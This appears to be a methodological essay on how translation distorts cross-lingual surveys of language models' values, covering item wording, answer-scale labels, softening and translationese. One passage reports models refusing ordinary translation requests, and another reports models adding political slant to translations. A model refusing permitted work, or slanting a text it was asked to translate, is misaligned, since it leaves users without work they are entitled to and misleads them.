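Statistical tests of this kind can show that answers are not comparable without identifying the phrase responsible. In *"Church attendance" question in WVS-5*, Rudnev (2016) read the questionnaires. In the fifth wave of the World Values Survey, national teams in Islamic societies were supposed to replace a question about attending religious services with one about praying. Only Morocco and Malaysia clearly did so, and the other seven versions that Rudnev checked asked about mosque attendance or were ambiguous. Someone who prays every day may rarely go to a mosque, so respondents in Morocco and Malaysia could seem more devout because they were asked about praying instead of attendance.

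Wording also changes over time. The University of Michigan's *Inglehart cited in story on perceived translational issues in World Values Survey* summarizes an article whose author argues that some large shifts in national values resulted partly from new translations between waves. The survey wave therefore matters as well as the language when comparing a model with human data.

### Adequate translations that a model misreads

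A model can give a misleading answer because an item was mistranslated, even if it understands every word. It can also misunderstand an item that was translated correctly, as an older experiment shows. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, studied small models that turn a sentence into a list of numbers and cannot hold a conversation. They put verbs with good and bad associations into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and found the direction along which the resulting numbers varied most. A sentence's position along this direction was its moral score, from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good).

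Hämmerl and colleagues then scored German–English and Czech–English pairs of film subtitles, after filtering out mistranslations. The multilingual model XLM-R scored the English phrase "pure poison" at −0.69 but its German equivalent, "Pures Gift", at +0.65, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English word "gift". A model trained only on German scored the German phrase at −0.61. The discrepancy therefore came from how XLM-R processed the German phrase, not from a bad translation.

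Other errors had no obvious cause. XLM-R scored "Ich erwürg dich!" at +0.90 and its English equivalent, "I'll strangle you!", at −0.62. It rated Czech sentences containing the word for "generous" negatively and those containing the word for "crowbar" very positively. It also misjudged English, scoring "Traitors like you!" at +0.72, apparently because of the words "like you". Hämmerl and colleagues looked at the 500 sentence pairs with the largest differences in each comparison, so these examples don't show how often such errors occur.

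The models also handled negation badly, so when Hämmerl and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, they removed "not", "never" and "a lack of" from several statements and reversed the scores. They made the same changes in the translations and acknowledge that the rewording may have changed what some statements imply.

These results are now historical, since a current chatbot can explain that "Gift" means poison in German and few researchers would still use XLM-R to measure values. But the distinction still matters for languages that a model is less proficient in. If scores in such a language change sharply when one good synonym replaces another, the model may be misinterpreting one of them.

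### Whether language models soften what they translate

Safety training discourages language models from producing offensive text, so a model used as a translator might tone down harsh items. This would make an extreme statement easier to agree with and a condemned act easier to excuse. No published study seems to have measured this effect in value questionnaires. Researchers could test for it directly by having native speakers of each language rate how strongly the items are worded, without seeing the other version.

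Skórski used Claude to translate about 50,000 social media posts from English into Polish, all from collections that human annotators had labelled for moral content. A Claude model judged samples of about 200 posts from each of ten sets. It found no problem in 94.6% of them, minor problems in 3.9%, and errors, including reversed meanings, in 1.5%. The minor category includes softened tone, but also inconsistent slang and formatting. Softening was therefore rare by this count, though one Claude model was assessing another's work. The translator had also been told to preserve vulgarity and aggression, so a researcher who simply asks for a translation may get a milder text.

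Skórski also trained classifiers to detect the moral labels in each language. The probability that a classifier ranks a post with a given label above one without it was usually only 0.01 to 0.02 lower in Polish. This is good evidence that the moral content remained recognizable, but weaker evidence that translation didn't soften the wording, because a classifier trained on Polish translations can learn to recognize milder wording if all the posts are milder.

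Studies of emotion in translated text report different effects. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, compared Italian machine translations of part of a Margaret Atwood novel with a published human translation. Of the twenty most emotional sentences in the human version, GPT-3.5 came close to the same intensity in five, and GPT-4 and Mistral in six each. The paper gives these results as 38% and 46%, which do not match a total of twenty. The remaining sentences could be too strong or too weak, so the figures don't show how often translation softened the emotion. In a larger Italian-to-English test, two other systems both produced too many emotional words. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that translation by small language models preserved most emotions but weakened the signal for some of the most intense ones.

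Research on offensive language gives little sign of a large effect, but it mostly addresses a different question. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) covers 207 languages and reports added toxicity in fewer than 1.5% of translations. This measure would miss translations that are milder than their source. In criminal-court texts, *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) estimates the effect of excessive caution on translation at 0.2%, which is too small for its judges to measure reliably.

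A model could also slant a text politically without making it milder. The GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* describes language models that changed "Biden" to "US President Biden" and added corrections to Russian government statements, but it gives no figures. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites a study that found a leftward slant in translations from Hebrew into English and a rightward slant from English into Hebrew, though not consistently across models. Checking only for softened words would miss such a slant in a translated political questionnaire.

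Outright refusals are easier to count than softened translations. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B refused up to 3% of requests to translate informal online posts, and up to 8% when the instructions included preserving profanity. An instruction meant to prevent softening can therefore leave some items untranslated. Refusals can also depend on the target language. In tests of older models for *MultiSlav* (2025), a sentence about an apartment that exploded was translated into Polish but triggered a content filter when the target was Czech. If a questionnaire loses its harshest item in just one language, the average in that language is calculated from a milder set of items, even if every remaining translation is perfect.

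## Answer scales that do not match across languages

A mistranslated answer scale affects every answer given on it, not just one as a mistranslated item does. Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner point out in *The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels on Item Response* that survey researchers have still paid little attention to how they label their scales.

A researcher can find one weak item by comparing it with the others, as in the earlier example about obedience. But if the Spanish word for "agree" is slightly too easy to choose, it affects every item, so none stands out and the model seems more agreeable in Spanish. Any other questionnaire with the same labels will show the same shift, so the false result may appear to replicate.

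### How a label changes the score

Survey statisticians often describe answer scales with the graded response model, which Samejima published in 1969. A respondent has a position θ on the value in question, and each answer *k* above the lowest has a threshold b_k:

P(answer at or above k) = logistic(a(θ − b_k))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 when x is 0. A threshold is therefore the position at which a respondent is as likely to answer below *k* as to answer *k* or higher. The number *a* sets how steeply the probability rises around the threshold.

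An invented scale has the answers 0 ("not at all"), 1 ("slightly"), 2 ("fairly") and 3 ("very"), with a = 2 and a respondent at θ = 0.4. The expected score is the sum of the probabilities of reaching 1, 2 and 3. In this example, a translator renders "fairly" with a stronger word, which moves the middle threshold from 0 to 0.5.

| Answer | Original threshold | Probability | Threshold in translation | Probability |
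|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | −1 | 0.94 | −1 | 0.94 |
| At least 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| At least 3 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Expected score | | 1.86 | | 1.62 |

The respondent's position is the same, but the most likely answer is now 1 instead of 2. A researcher who assumed the original thresholds would put the respondent at about 0.14.

The effect also depends on the respondent's position. At θ = 2, the same change of label lowers the expected score by only 0.03. A scale error is therefore present in every item but has the largest effect where a model's position is close to the altered threshold, so the model's views can appear to change between languages only on certain topics.

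The formula depends only on the difference θ − b_k, so raising every threshold by 0.3 gives exactly the same answers as lowering the position by 0.3. This ambiguity also limits invariance tests.

### Agreement labels in surveys of people

The International Social Survey Programme runs a yearly survey in more than 40 countries. Its English agreement scale has the labels "strongly agree", "agree", "neither agree nor disagree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree". Villar (2009), in *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, found that many national versions softened the second and fourth labels, for example to "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree". In 2002 the Swiss questionnaire used *d'accordo* ("in agreement") for "agree" in Italian but *plutôt d'accord* ("rather in agreement") in French. Portugal used a softened label until 1999 and again after 2004.

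The European Social Survey had fewer such cases, but in its first round the French questionnaire for Belgium used *plutôt oui* ("rather yes") in one part and *plutôt d'accord* ("rather agree") in another. The Dutch questionnaire for the same country used plain *eens* ("agree") throughout.

With softened labels, someone who simply agrees has to choose between "somewhat" and "strongly", and some will choose "strongly". Villar compared five years of data and found more answers at the ends of the scale wherever the labels were softened. The difference was about 8 percentage points in 2000 and about 30 in 2002. The type of label accounted for 28% to 67% of the variation between countries in how often people chose an endpoint, but it had no effect on their general tendency to agree.

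In the threshold model, a translation that softens the inner labels moves the two outer thresholds towards the middle. A model that leans towards agreement will then score higher, and one that leans towards disagreement will score lower. A researcher could easily conclude that the model is more opinionated in that language.

Villar's comparison is observational, and countries with softened labels may differ in other ways. To reduce this problem, she pooled Brazil, Denmark and the Czech Republic, which had softened labels, and compared them with Mexico, Germany and Poland, which had close translations. The inner labels again separated people with different attitudes less well in the softened group. Villar also reports one experiment, by Smith, on the label "pretty happy", which the General Social Survey in the United States translated into Spanish as *feliz* ("happy"). The wording of this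 label affected how many people chose "very happy".

Answer labels may need to match across languages in familiarity as well as strength. A French team could translate "strongly agree" literally as *fortement d'accord* or more idiomatically as *tout à fait d'accord*. Weijters and colleagues tested whether people avoid endpoint labels that sound strong or prefer those that sound familiar. In Dutch, *volledig eens* ("completely agree") is both stronger and more familiar than *sterk eens* ("strongly agree"), so the two explanations predict opposite results. Across their studies, people chose the familiar labels more often. A literal translation can therefore reduce the number of endpoint answers just because it sounds odd. Weijters and colleagues suggest matching labels across languages by how many search engine hits they get. Familiarity could matter at least as much for language models, which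 learn from how often words occur together.

### Midpoints, spacing and direction

The middle of a scale can mean a neutral opinion or no opinion. In the Japanese version of the agreement scale, the midpoint is *dochira tomo ienai* ("cannot say which"). Villar compares it with the British questionnaire, which has "neither agree nor disagree" and a separate option, "can't choose", that the Japanese one lacks. The problem can arise even without translation, since the Australian version used "Yes!!", "Yes", "??", "No" and "No!!", with "??" as the midpoint.

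Companies often train chatbots to avoid taking sides on political questions. Such a model may well choose the Japanese midpoint, "cannot say which", on an item where it would lean one way if the midpoint were "neither agree nor disagree". The scoring rule counts either midpoint as a 3, so the model would look more moderate in Japanese.

Scoring the labels from 1 to 5 also treats the steps between them as equal. For the statement that a pre-school child is likely to suffer if the mother works, Villar estimated the British thresholds between answers at −1.81, −0.36, 0.19 and 1.61. The middle answer covers a range of 0.55, while its two neighbours each cover more than 1.4. Researchers who average numerical codes, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues do with the Political Compass, have to accept some of this unevenness. The unevenness creates an artifact if the translated labels divide the range differently.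 Villar's estimates can't be used to check this, because she fitted each country separately and the zero point and unit differ between countries.

Researchers can compare labels more directly by asking people to rate the strength of each one, such as from 0 to 20. In a study of German and American respondents, Mohler, Smith and Harkness found that translated pairs matched well overall, but some apparently good pairs received different ratings in the two countries. However, ratings of labels in isolation may overstate the labels' effect when they appear in a list. Villar describes a later study by Smith and colleagues, who replaced the usual codes in survey data with such ratings and found that correlations between answers became weaker. They suspect that people treat labels as evenly spaced once they see them in order.

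In the same ratings, the Japanese endpoints were milder than the English and German ones. Villar thinks the Japanese team did this deliberately to compensate for Japanese respondents' reluctance to choose endpoints. If a language model answering in Japanese doesn't share that reluctance, the adjustment becomes an artifact.

A cruder mismatch occurs when the scale runs in opposite directions in the two languages. On Libovický's scale 1 means strong agreement, while on many others it means strong disagreement. If a translation reverses the order and the scoring rule stays the same, every item is scored backwards, as if the translation had dropped a "not", and an average of 2.2 on a five-point scale becomes 3.8. A researcher can detect this by correlating the item scores in the two languages, since a complete reversal should make the correlation negative.

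A single reversed label is harder to catch. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Google Translate translated "a little agree" into a Korean phrase meaning "hardly agree". The researchers corrected the error, but they could have missed it because they checked only a random sample of the machine translations. The faulty label leaves no option for mild agreement, so a model that would have chosen that option may choose the midpoint or a stronger label instead.

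### English labels and lost replies

Some researchers may leave the labels in English and translate only the items. This removes any mismatch between labels, but mixing languages in the prompt may pull the answers towards those the model gives in English, so a small difference between languages would be hard to interpret. English can also remain by accident. One prompt in *Survey Response Generation* (2025) introduces the answer options in German and continues in English with "You only respond with the most probable answer option", though this may be a slip in the printed table.

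Labels also affect which replies a researcher can score. Suppose the Spanish scale offers *totalmente de acuerdo* ("totally agree") and the model writes the equally natural *muy de acuerdo* ("very much in agreement"). A program that looks for the exact label will discard the reply. If 40 of 100 replies should be scored 5 and 60 should be scored 4, the true average is 4.4. If the program discards half of the 5s, the average falls to 4.25, even though every remaining reply is scored correctly.

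*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compares models in the six official languages of the United Nations and filters out poor responses in each language. This filter is sensible, but it can create a difference between languages if some answers fail more often in one of them. Asking again until the model gives a valid answer has the same drawback. A better method is to let the model answer freely and then classify the reply. In *Survey Response Generation*, the classification prompt asks whether a reply expresses a preference for exactly one option. Whichever method they use, researchers should report how many replies they lose in each language.

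### How language models react to labels and their order

The early experiments on models used English. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 2,578 pairs of survey questions, with 50 answers to each question. Each pair had an original question and a version with a change such as reversed options, an added "don't know" or a missing midpoint. The study tested whether the models would react as people do. When a midpoint is removed, for instance, people tend to move to the mild options on either side.

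None of the nine models followed the human pattern on every change. All of them also reacted to spelling errors that people ignore, and the versions trained as chatbots usually reacted more strongly than the base versions. These models are several generations old, so the effect sizes are of little use today. The comparison with spelling errors is still worth copying, because a reaction to new labels means little if a few misspelled words produce an equally large one.

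*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that small models favoured the option marked "A". When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", the models favoured "I" instead. This is probably because both letters often begin English sentences. When the letters used as labels were similarly common, the models' choices depended more on the order of the options. A translation that keeps the letters may therefore change their effect, since "A" is a word in English and Spanish but not in German. Randomising the letters and the order of the options across runs should average out most of these effects.

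*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) isolates the answer format more carefully than earlier work. A language model rewrote survey questions as statements with a four-point agreement scale, and a program generated the other scales from that one, so the content stays the same when the scale changes. A study of translated labels would need the same control.

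### The labels in Aksoy's study

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave four models the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in eight languages, 100 times per language. The questionnaire has 36 statements, six for each of six foundations, including equality (everyone should get the same) and proportionality (people should get what they earn). The five possible answers are "Does not describe me at all" (1), "Slightly describes me" (2), "Moderately describes me" (3), "Describes me fairly well" (4) and "Describes me extremely well" (5).

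The statements came from the official translations, but Aksoy machine-translated the instructions, which contain the answer labels, and native speakers checked the result. The paper prints only the English prompt, so readers can't tell how strong "fairly well" is in the other seven languages, or whether the labels match the official ones that human respondents saw.

The instructions also forbid the model to say "cannot", "unable", "instead", "as", "however", "it", "unfortunately" or "important", presumably to prevent refusals and explanations. None of these words appears in the English labels, but their translations might appear in translated labels. One possible Chinese version of the lowest label, 完全不能描述我, contains 不能, the ordinary word for "cannot". If the list was left in English, it would do little to restrict answers in Chinese. Another rule forbids negative sentences about the subject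 of the prompt, although the lowest label is itself a negative sentence.

These rules did not always stop models from choosing the lowest label. Llama 3.1 averaged 1.33 on equality in Arabic, so at least two thirds of its answers must have been 1. The rules could still have affected answers in other languages or from other models.

Aksoy interprets the differences between languages as signs that the models adapt to language and culture. The Spanish scores suggest that the answer scale may partly explain them. The table shows averages over the six foundations, calculated from Aksoy's results.

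| Model | English | Spanish | Foundations lower in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.88 | 2.77 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.82 | 3.25 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.56 | 2.74 | 6 of 6 |
| MistralNeMo | 2.94 | 2.85 | 5 of 6 |

All four models scored lower in Spanish on both equality and proportionality. These are competing ideas of fairness, so a model that moved from one to the other should have scored lower on one and higher on the other. Agreeing with any statement in the questionnaire raises the score for its foundation, so Spanish answer labels that are too strong would lower all the scores.

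Llama 3.1's results fit this explanation especially well. The four foundations on which it scored about 4 in English fell by 1.08 to 1.40 points in Spanish, while the two on which it scored 2.67 fell by 0.15 or less, roughly as expected if the Spanish label for "fairly well" were too strong. But moving a single threshold can lower an expected score by at most one point, so at least one other label, or the model's position, must have changed too. MistralNeMo also scored 0.63 higher on care in Spanish, which a shared label problem alone can't explain. The scores give good reason to suspect the Spanish labels, but proof would require running the same statements with different labels.

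### Anchoring vignettes

In 2004, Gary King and colleagues proposed a way to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Respondents rate themselves and also rate invented people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. If everyone reads the same description, differences in how they rate it should reflect differences in how they use the scale.

For example, a vignette might describe Marta, who spends every Saturday helping at a hospital. In English, a model gives Marta a 5 for compassion and itself a 4. In Spanish, it gives Marta a 4 and itself a 3. It places itself one step below Marta both times, so the Spanish labels probably explain its lower score. If Marta still got a 5 in Spanish while the model gave itself a 3, the labels would be a less likely cause. A researcher can estimate all the thresholds by using several vignettes that range from an indifferent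 person to a devoted one.

The method assumes that respondents use the same thresholds for themselves as for the people in the vignettes, and that each vignette describes the same position on the value in every language. Both assumptions are doubtful for language models. Many chatbots are trained to say that they have no personal feelings, so a model may treat "describes me" differently from "describes Marta". The vignettes must also be translated, which brings the usual difficulties of translating stories. Even if the translation is perfect, a model with stricter standards of compassion in Spanish would rate Marta lower, and that difference in standards is what the researcher wants to measure. Vignettes that state plain facts, such as hours or sums of money, reduce this risk but don't remove it.

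### Testing the labels alone

No one seems to have published a study that keeps translated items fixed and varies only the translated labels. Such a study would be simple to run with the 36 Spanish statements from Aksoy's questionnaire and five sets of labels: the official ones, a literal translation, an idiomatic one, one with a softer fourth label, and the English originals. Running each combination 20 times in each of two option orders would produce 7,200 short replies per model.

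The statements and their language stay the same, so differences between the four Spanish sets would come from the labels. The English set would also show the effect of mixing languages in a prompt. If the four Spanish averages differed by 0.5, a shift of 0.6 between English and Spanish would be weak evidence about the model's values, but if they differed by only 0.05, the labels would be unlikely to explain that shift.

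Changing the English labels in similar ways would show whether the model is equally sensitive to their wording in both languages. Adding statements that oppose each foundation would help separate the model's values from its use of the scale. A model that cares less about loyalty in Spanish should agree more with statements against loyalty, whereas labels that are too strong would lower agreement with statements both for and against it.

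## Translationese and the traces of the source language

A native speaker may notice that a questionnaire is a translation even when every word is correct and the answer labels match. *Translationese* means the features that distinguish translated text from text first written in the same language. Gellerstam introduced the term in 1986, and *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) repeats one of his examples. English speakers often say "a silly thing happened", while Swedes would rather say the equivalent of "something silly happened". The word-for-word translation, *en fånig sak hände*, is accurate, but such phrases are more common in translations than in Swedish originals.

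### Four proposed features

Researchers usually list four features of translationese. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) classes three of them as proposed universals of translation and the fourth, interference, as a "law". The first three examples below are invented.

- *Simplification*: translators use a smaller vocabulary and plainer constructions. "Frugal", "thrifty" and "careful with money" all become the same word.
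- *Explicitation*: translators spell out what the original only implies. "He drank. He lost his job" becomes "He drank, so he lost his job", which puts more of the blame on him.
- *Normalization*: translators replace unusual language with conventional language. A character's "I ain't sorry" becomes "I am not sorry".
- *Interference*: patterns of the source language carry over, as in the Swedish "silly thing".

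Scholars disagree on how universal these features are. According to *Principle Interference in Technical and Scientific Translation* (2024), Toury claimed as early as 1978 that interference was very likely universal. But *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) points out that the strength and form of translationese vary considerably, and *Lost in Translationese?* (2023) adds that human and machine translations differ in this respect. Normalization makes a text more typical of the target language and interference makes it less typical, so almost any difference from original texts could be evidence for one of them. Measurements don't always show which feature is responsible. For instance, researchers expect translated text to be harder for a language model to predict, but *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese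 Classification* (2021) lists simplification, explicitation and interference as possible reasons.

There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that translations carry traces of their particular source language. Simple classifiers can reliably tell translated from original text and even identify the source language. Koppel and Ordan therefore wrote of "dialects" of translationese, a term that *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) also uses. For questionnaires, the dialect probably matters more than any features common to all translations, because most questionnaires in use were first written in English and their translations share its traces.

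A faultless translation can be full of translationese, but the line between translationese and error is not always clear. Swedish omits the article before an occupation, and one handbook lists *Jag är en översättare* ("I am a translator") as a typical trace of English. The annotators who worked for Kunz and colleagues marked a similar phrase as a grammatical mistake. Kunz and colleagues also discuss the line "We're talking murder, here", from a police investigation. Two systems translated the verb as *pratar*, which isn't wrong but makes the matter sound less serious than the more formal *talar* would. A similar change of tone in a moral vignette could affect a model's verdict.

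### Language models as translators

Older dedicated translation systems had a reputation for being literal, and researchers hoped that language models would do better because they are trained on so much natural text. In *Analysing Translation Artifacts*, Sizov, España-Bonet and colleagues (2024) used the proceedings of the European Parliament to train classifiers to distinguish sentences first written in German from sentences translated into German. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifiers reached 79% for human translations, 83% to 92% for five dedicated systems, and 83% to 94% for five language models. The averages for the two kinds of system were almost identical (88.6% and 88.4%), so on this measure the language models came no closer to original German, though all five were small. Sizov and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a system's translation quality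 and how easily the classifier recognized its output.

Newer models translate more idiomatically. Kunz and colleagues compared GPT-5 with OPUS-MT, an older dedicated translation system, on 600 lines from film subtitles. GPT-5 had fewer problems of almost every kind, and an annotator found its version as acceptable as a human one in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OPUS-MT because the annotators had picked lines it translated awkwardly.

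Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, asked three expert translators to mark unnatural passages in machine translations of whole documents. They counted a document as clearly unnatural if the marked passages made up more than 20% of it. Averaged over all models and prompts, 45% of translations from English into Chinese and 51% from German into English were clearly unnatural. Asking for a natural style did not reliably help, and in one comparison it raised GPT-4's share of clearly unnatural translations from 50% to 53%. Asking GPT-4 to polish its own finished translation worked much better, cutting the share from 43% to 25%.

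Human correction doesn't remove the traces either. Toral compared corrected machine translations with translations people made from scratch, in five language directions, and found the corrected ones simpler, more normalized and closer to the source language. Libovický's German and Czech prompts are also corrected machine translations and may have the same problem.

### How translationese could change a value score

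English-like phrasing could pull an answer towards the one the model gives in English. A sentence built on an English pattern may resemble the English sentences from which the model learned most of what it has read on the topic. If *E* is the English score, *N* the score on natural Spanish and *w* the strength of the pull, the score on translated Spanish would be:

N + w(E − N)

This makes the two languages look more alike than they are, and so hides part of a real difference.

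Alternatively, an unnatural register could make the item harder to interpret. If the model then picks the midpoint, or answers at random, in a share *p* of its runs, the expected score on a five-point scale becomes:

N + p(3 − N)

Random answers don't cancel out here, because a model that scores near one end of the scale has more room to move inward than outward. The table shows both formulas applied to three invented items, with *w* and *p* each set to 0.2.

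| English | Natural Spanish | Translated Spanish, pull towards English | Translated Spanish, drift towards the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

On the top item, the drift creates a difference of 0.3 that natural wording would not produce. On the middle item, it hides a fifth of a real difference. The bottom item doesn't help tell them apart, because the English score is already at the midpoint.

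Two observations can help distinguish a pull towards the source language from the effect of awkward wording. Awkward wording that makes a model answer randomly increases the spread between runs, while a pull towards English need not. A questionnaire translated from Japanese should also pull answers towards those the model gives in Japanese, whereas equally awkward wording should push them towards the middle of the scale whatever the source language.

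The effect of translationese depends largely on whether a model assigns it a lower probability than natural text. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability. In Chinese, a literal rendering of "cats suffer night blindness" had a perplexity of 335 and a natural one 154, and translations with more passages marked as translationese tended to have higher perplexity. In Swedish, by contrast, Kunz and colleagues found that the smaller models they tested often gave the translationese version a higher probability than the idiomatic one, even when the English was not provided.

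The two studies used different languages and models. One possible explanation is that models were trained on relatively little Swedish, and that translations make up a large share of web text in smaller languages. According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, models tuned on translated data develop weaker preferences for idiomatic language. For such a model, an awkward questionnaire is ordinary text, so its answers would be less likely to drift towards the middle but could still be pulled towards English.

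Some research on model internals makes that pull plausible. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) steered models towards a topic by adding a vector to their internal activations. When a model was writing in another language, vectors computed from English generally worked better than vectors computed from that language, which suggests that the models partly choose their words in English. But if that happens with every Spanish text, the English influence applies to natural Spanish too, and rewording an item would change little.

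### Evidence from tests with right answers

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* drew attention to the problem in 2020. Artetxe and colleagues used a task in which a model labels pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Each label was correct for a third of the pairs. XLM-R, trained on English, labeled 33.2% of the original English pairs neutral and 37.8% of their professional translations into 14 other languages. When its training text was first machine-translated into Finnish and back, it labeled 32.9% of the translations neutral.

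To check whether translation or the change of language was responsible, Artetxe and colleagues collected 2,490 new pairs in Spanish and commissioned English translations. Training on the round-trip text raised another model's accuracy on these translations from 78.7% to 80.5%. Its accuracy on pairs first written in English fell slightly, from 92.1% to 91.4%. XLM-R showed no clear gain on the Spanish originals.

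"Neutral" here names a logical relation between sentences, so the rise in "neutral" answers does not indicate a shift towards moderate opinions. Artetxe and colleagues also distinguish their effect from translationese, because it came from translating paired sentences separately. Their result is better evidence that small changes in wording can alter the distribution of a model's answers.

In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li look for translationese more directly. They define the "translation tax" as the part of a model's test score that comes from traces of English in translated questions, and they estimate it in four ways for tests translated from English into Chinese.

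| Comparison | Result in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Original English questions minus the same questions after a trip through Chinese and back, three GPT models | +2.2 (95% interval 0.1 to 4.4) |
| Ratings of how visible the English traces are, set against the effect of the round trip | No usable result, as 25 of 26 questions showed no effect |
| Translated Chinese test minus an exam written in Chinese, six models | −12.5 to +4.0, depending on the model |
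| Chinese questions rewritten to sound natural minus the translated ones, five models | +2.5 (95% interval −1.7 to 7.1) |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Round-trip translation adds new errors, and its result is no longer distinguishable from zero when the GPT model whose replies were hardest to score is excluded. The exam written in Chinese has different questions from the translated test. DeepSeek and Qwen models scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on the translated test, but this may only mean that Chinese companies' models know Chinese exam material well.

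The rewriting experiment is the most relevant here because only it keeps the content fixed. A DeepSeek model was instructed to rewrite 119 translated questions while preserving their meaning, difficulty and correct answer. Lin and colleagues report that more natural wording helped mainly on "high-residue" questions, where accuracy rose by 10.3 points. On "low-residue" questions, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. They take this as a sign that the benefit grows with the amount of translationese.

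That conclusion is doubtful because they sorted the questions by the models' results, not by the wording. A question counted as high-residue if all three GPT models answered it correctly in English and at least one got it wrong in Chinese. It counted as low-residue if all three were right in both languages. A model that gets a question wrong once will often do better on the next attempt, whatever the wording, while a model that was right every time can only stay the same or get worse. At least for the GPT models, a pattern like this could therefore appear even if naturalness had no effect. Running the unchanged translations a second time would show how much of the 10.3 points is due to chance. If some of the gain is real, it suggests that awkward Chinese confused the models, not that traces of English helped them.

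Rewriting can also change the content by accident. Two people checked 50 rewrites, and both accepted 46. One rewrite had lost the list of statements the question was about, and another raised a concern about half-sisters and step-sisters. The average gain on the 46 accepted questions was only 0.9 points. In an earlier round of scoring, the rewritten questions had the answer letters printed twice. This error produced an apparent difference between GPT and Chinese models, which disappeared after the correction.

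### Evidence from rated replies

Chatbots often get open-ended prompts, which have no answer key. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) took 250 prompts that people had written in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish, and translated them into another language and back with four translation systems. Two small chat models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B, answered the original and round-trip prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better of the two models' replies to each prompt. Kreutzer and colleagues then subtracted Gemma's share of wins from Aya's.

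On the original prompts, Aya led by 0.18 on average. On the round-trip prompts, its lead ranged from 0.20 with Google Translate to 0.32. In Turkish, its lead grew from 0.29 to at least 0.40 with every translator. In Chinese, Gemma led by 0.21 on the original prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant, but Aya led significantly with two of the translators.

Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that Aya handles translated prompts better because its training data included many of them. The largest change came when Aya Expanse 32B, a bigger version of the same model, did the translating, so Aya may also perform better on text phrased by a related model. This matters for value studies that compare models, such as the one by Rystrøm and colleagues, in which gpt-3.5-turbo both translated the prompts and answered them. However, round-trip translation introduces mistranslations as well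 as translationese, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Better translations tended to change the result less.

Language models can also favour translationese when they judge text. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of texts in 30 languages. One text in each pair was written by a person, and the other was a version machine-translated into another language and back. They presented each pair in both orders and kept only the choices that stayed the same. GPT-4o showed little bias towards the machine version in languages with a lot of training data, but a strong bias in languages with little. The machine version was chosen more often when a model's internal representation of it was closer to English.

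This is the best evidence so far that a model responds to English-like phrasing. But it is only a correlation, and it measures which text the model prefers, not whether the model agrees with an opinion. In a language that GPT-4o reads poorly, it may prefer the machine version just because that version is easier to understand.

### A test on value items

Value items have no right answers, so clearer wording could raise or lower agreement. Nor do 2.5 points of accuracy correspond to any distance on a five-point scale. But with value items too, wording can matter when the content stays the same, and models differ in how they react to it.

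No experiment seems to have varied the naturalness of value items while keeping their meaning fixed. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) had bilingual reviewers rate whether a native speaker would phrase each translated survey question that way, but it did not test models on more and less natural versions. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people probe whether they are talking to an AI, found that French translations of its vignettes had lost their conversational tone, and used separate translation prompts for different kinds of text.

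Other checks test only whether the translation preserves meaning. In *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025), two language models verified that samples of machine-translated text had kept their meaning. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which studies interpersonal advice, repeats its analysis on the 56% of prompts that came closest to the original after back-translation, and 59 of 60 differences keep their direction. This makes mistranslation a less likely explanation for the differences, but a literal translation can easily pass such a filter. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues swapped official translations for machine ones, they compared two texts that could both contain translationese.

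A test could borrow the method of *Lost in Translation* (2026), which used a model to translate the same Chinese prompts into English at several levels of proficiency. For example, one phrase is "introduce Chinese food to classmate" at the lowest level and "introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates" at the highest. Human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the content. That would be too low for value items, because one lost qualifier can change the answer.

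For value items, native Spanish writers could therefore produce two versions of, say, 60 statements from the World Values Survey, one natural and one that follows English patterns closely. Raters who don't know which is which would judge strength and naturalness separately, and only pairs of equal strength would stay in. After the model has answered the English and both Spanish versions many times, a researcher can estimate the pull and the drift together:

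translated score − natural score = w(E − N) + p(3 − N)

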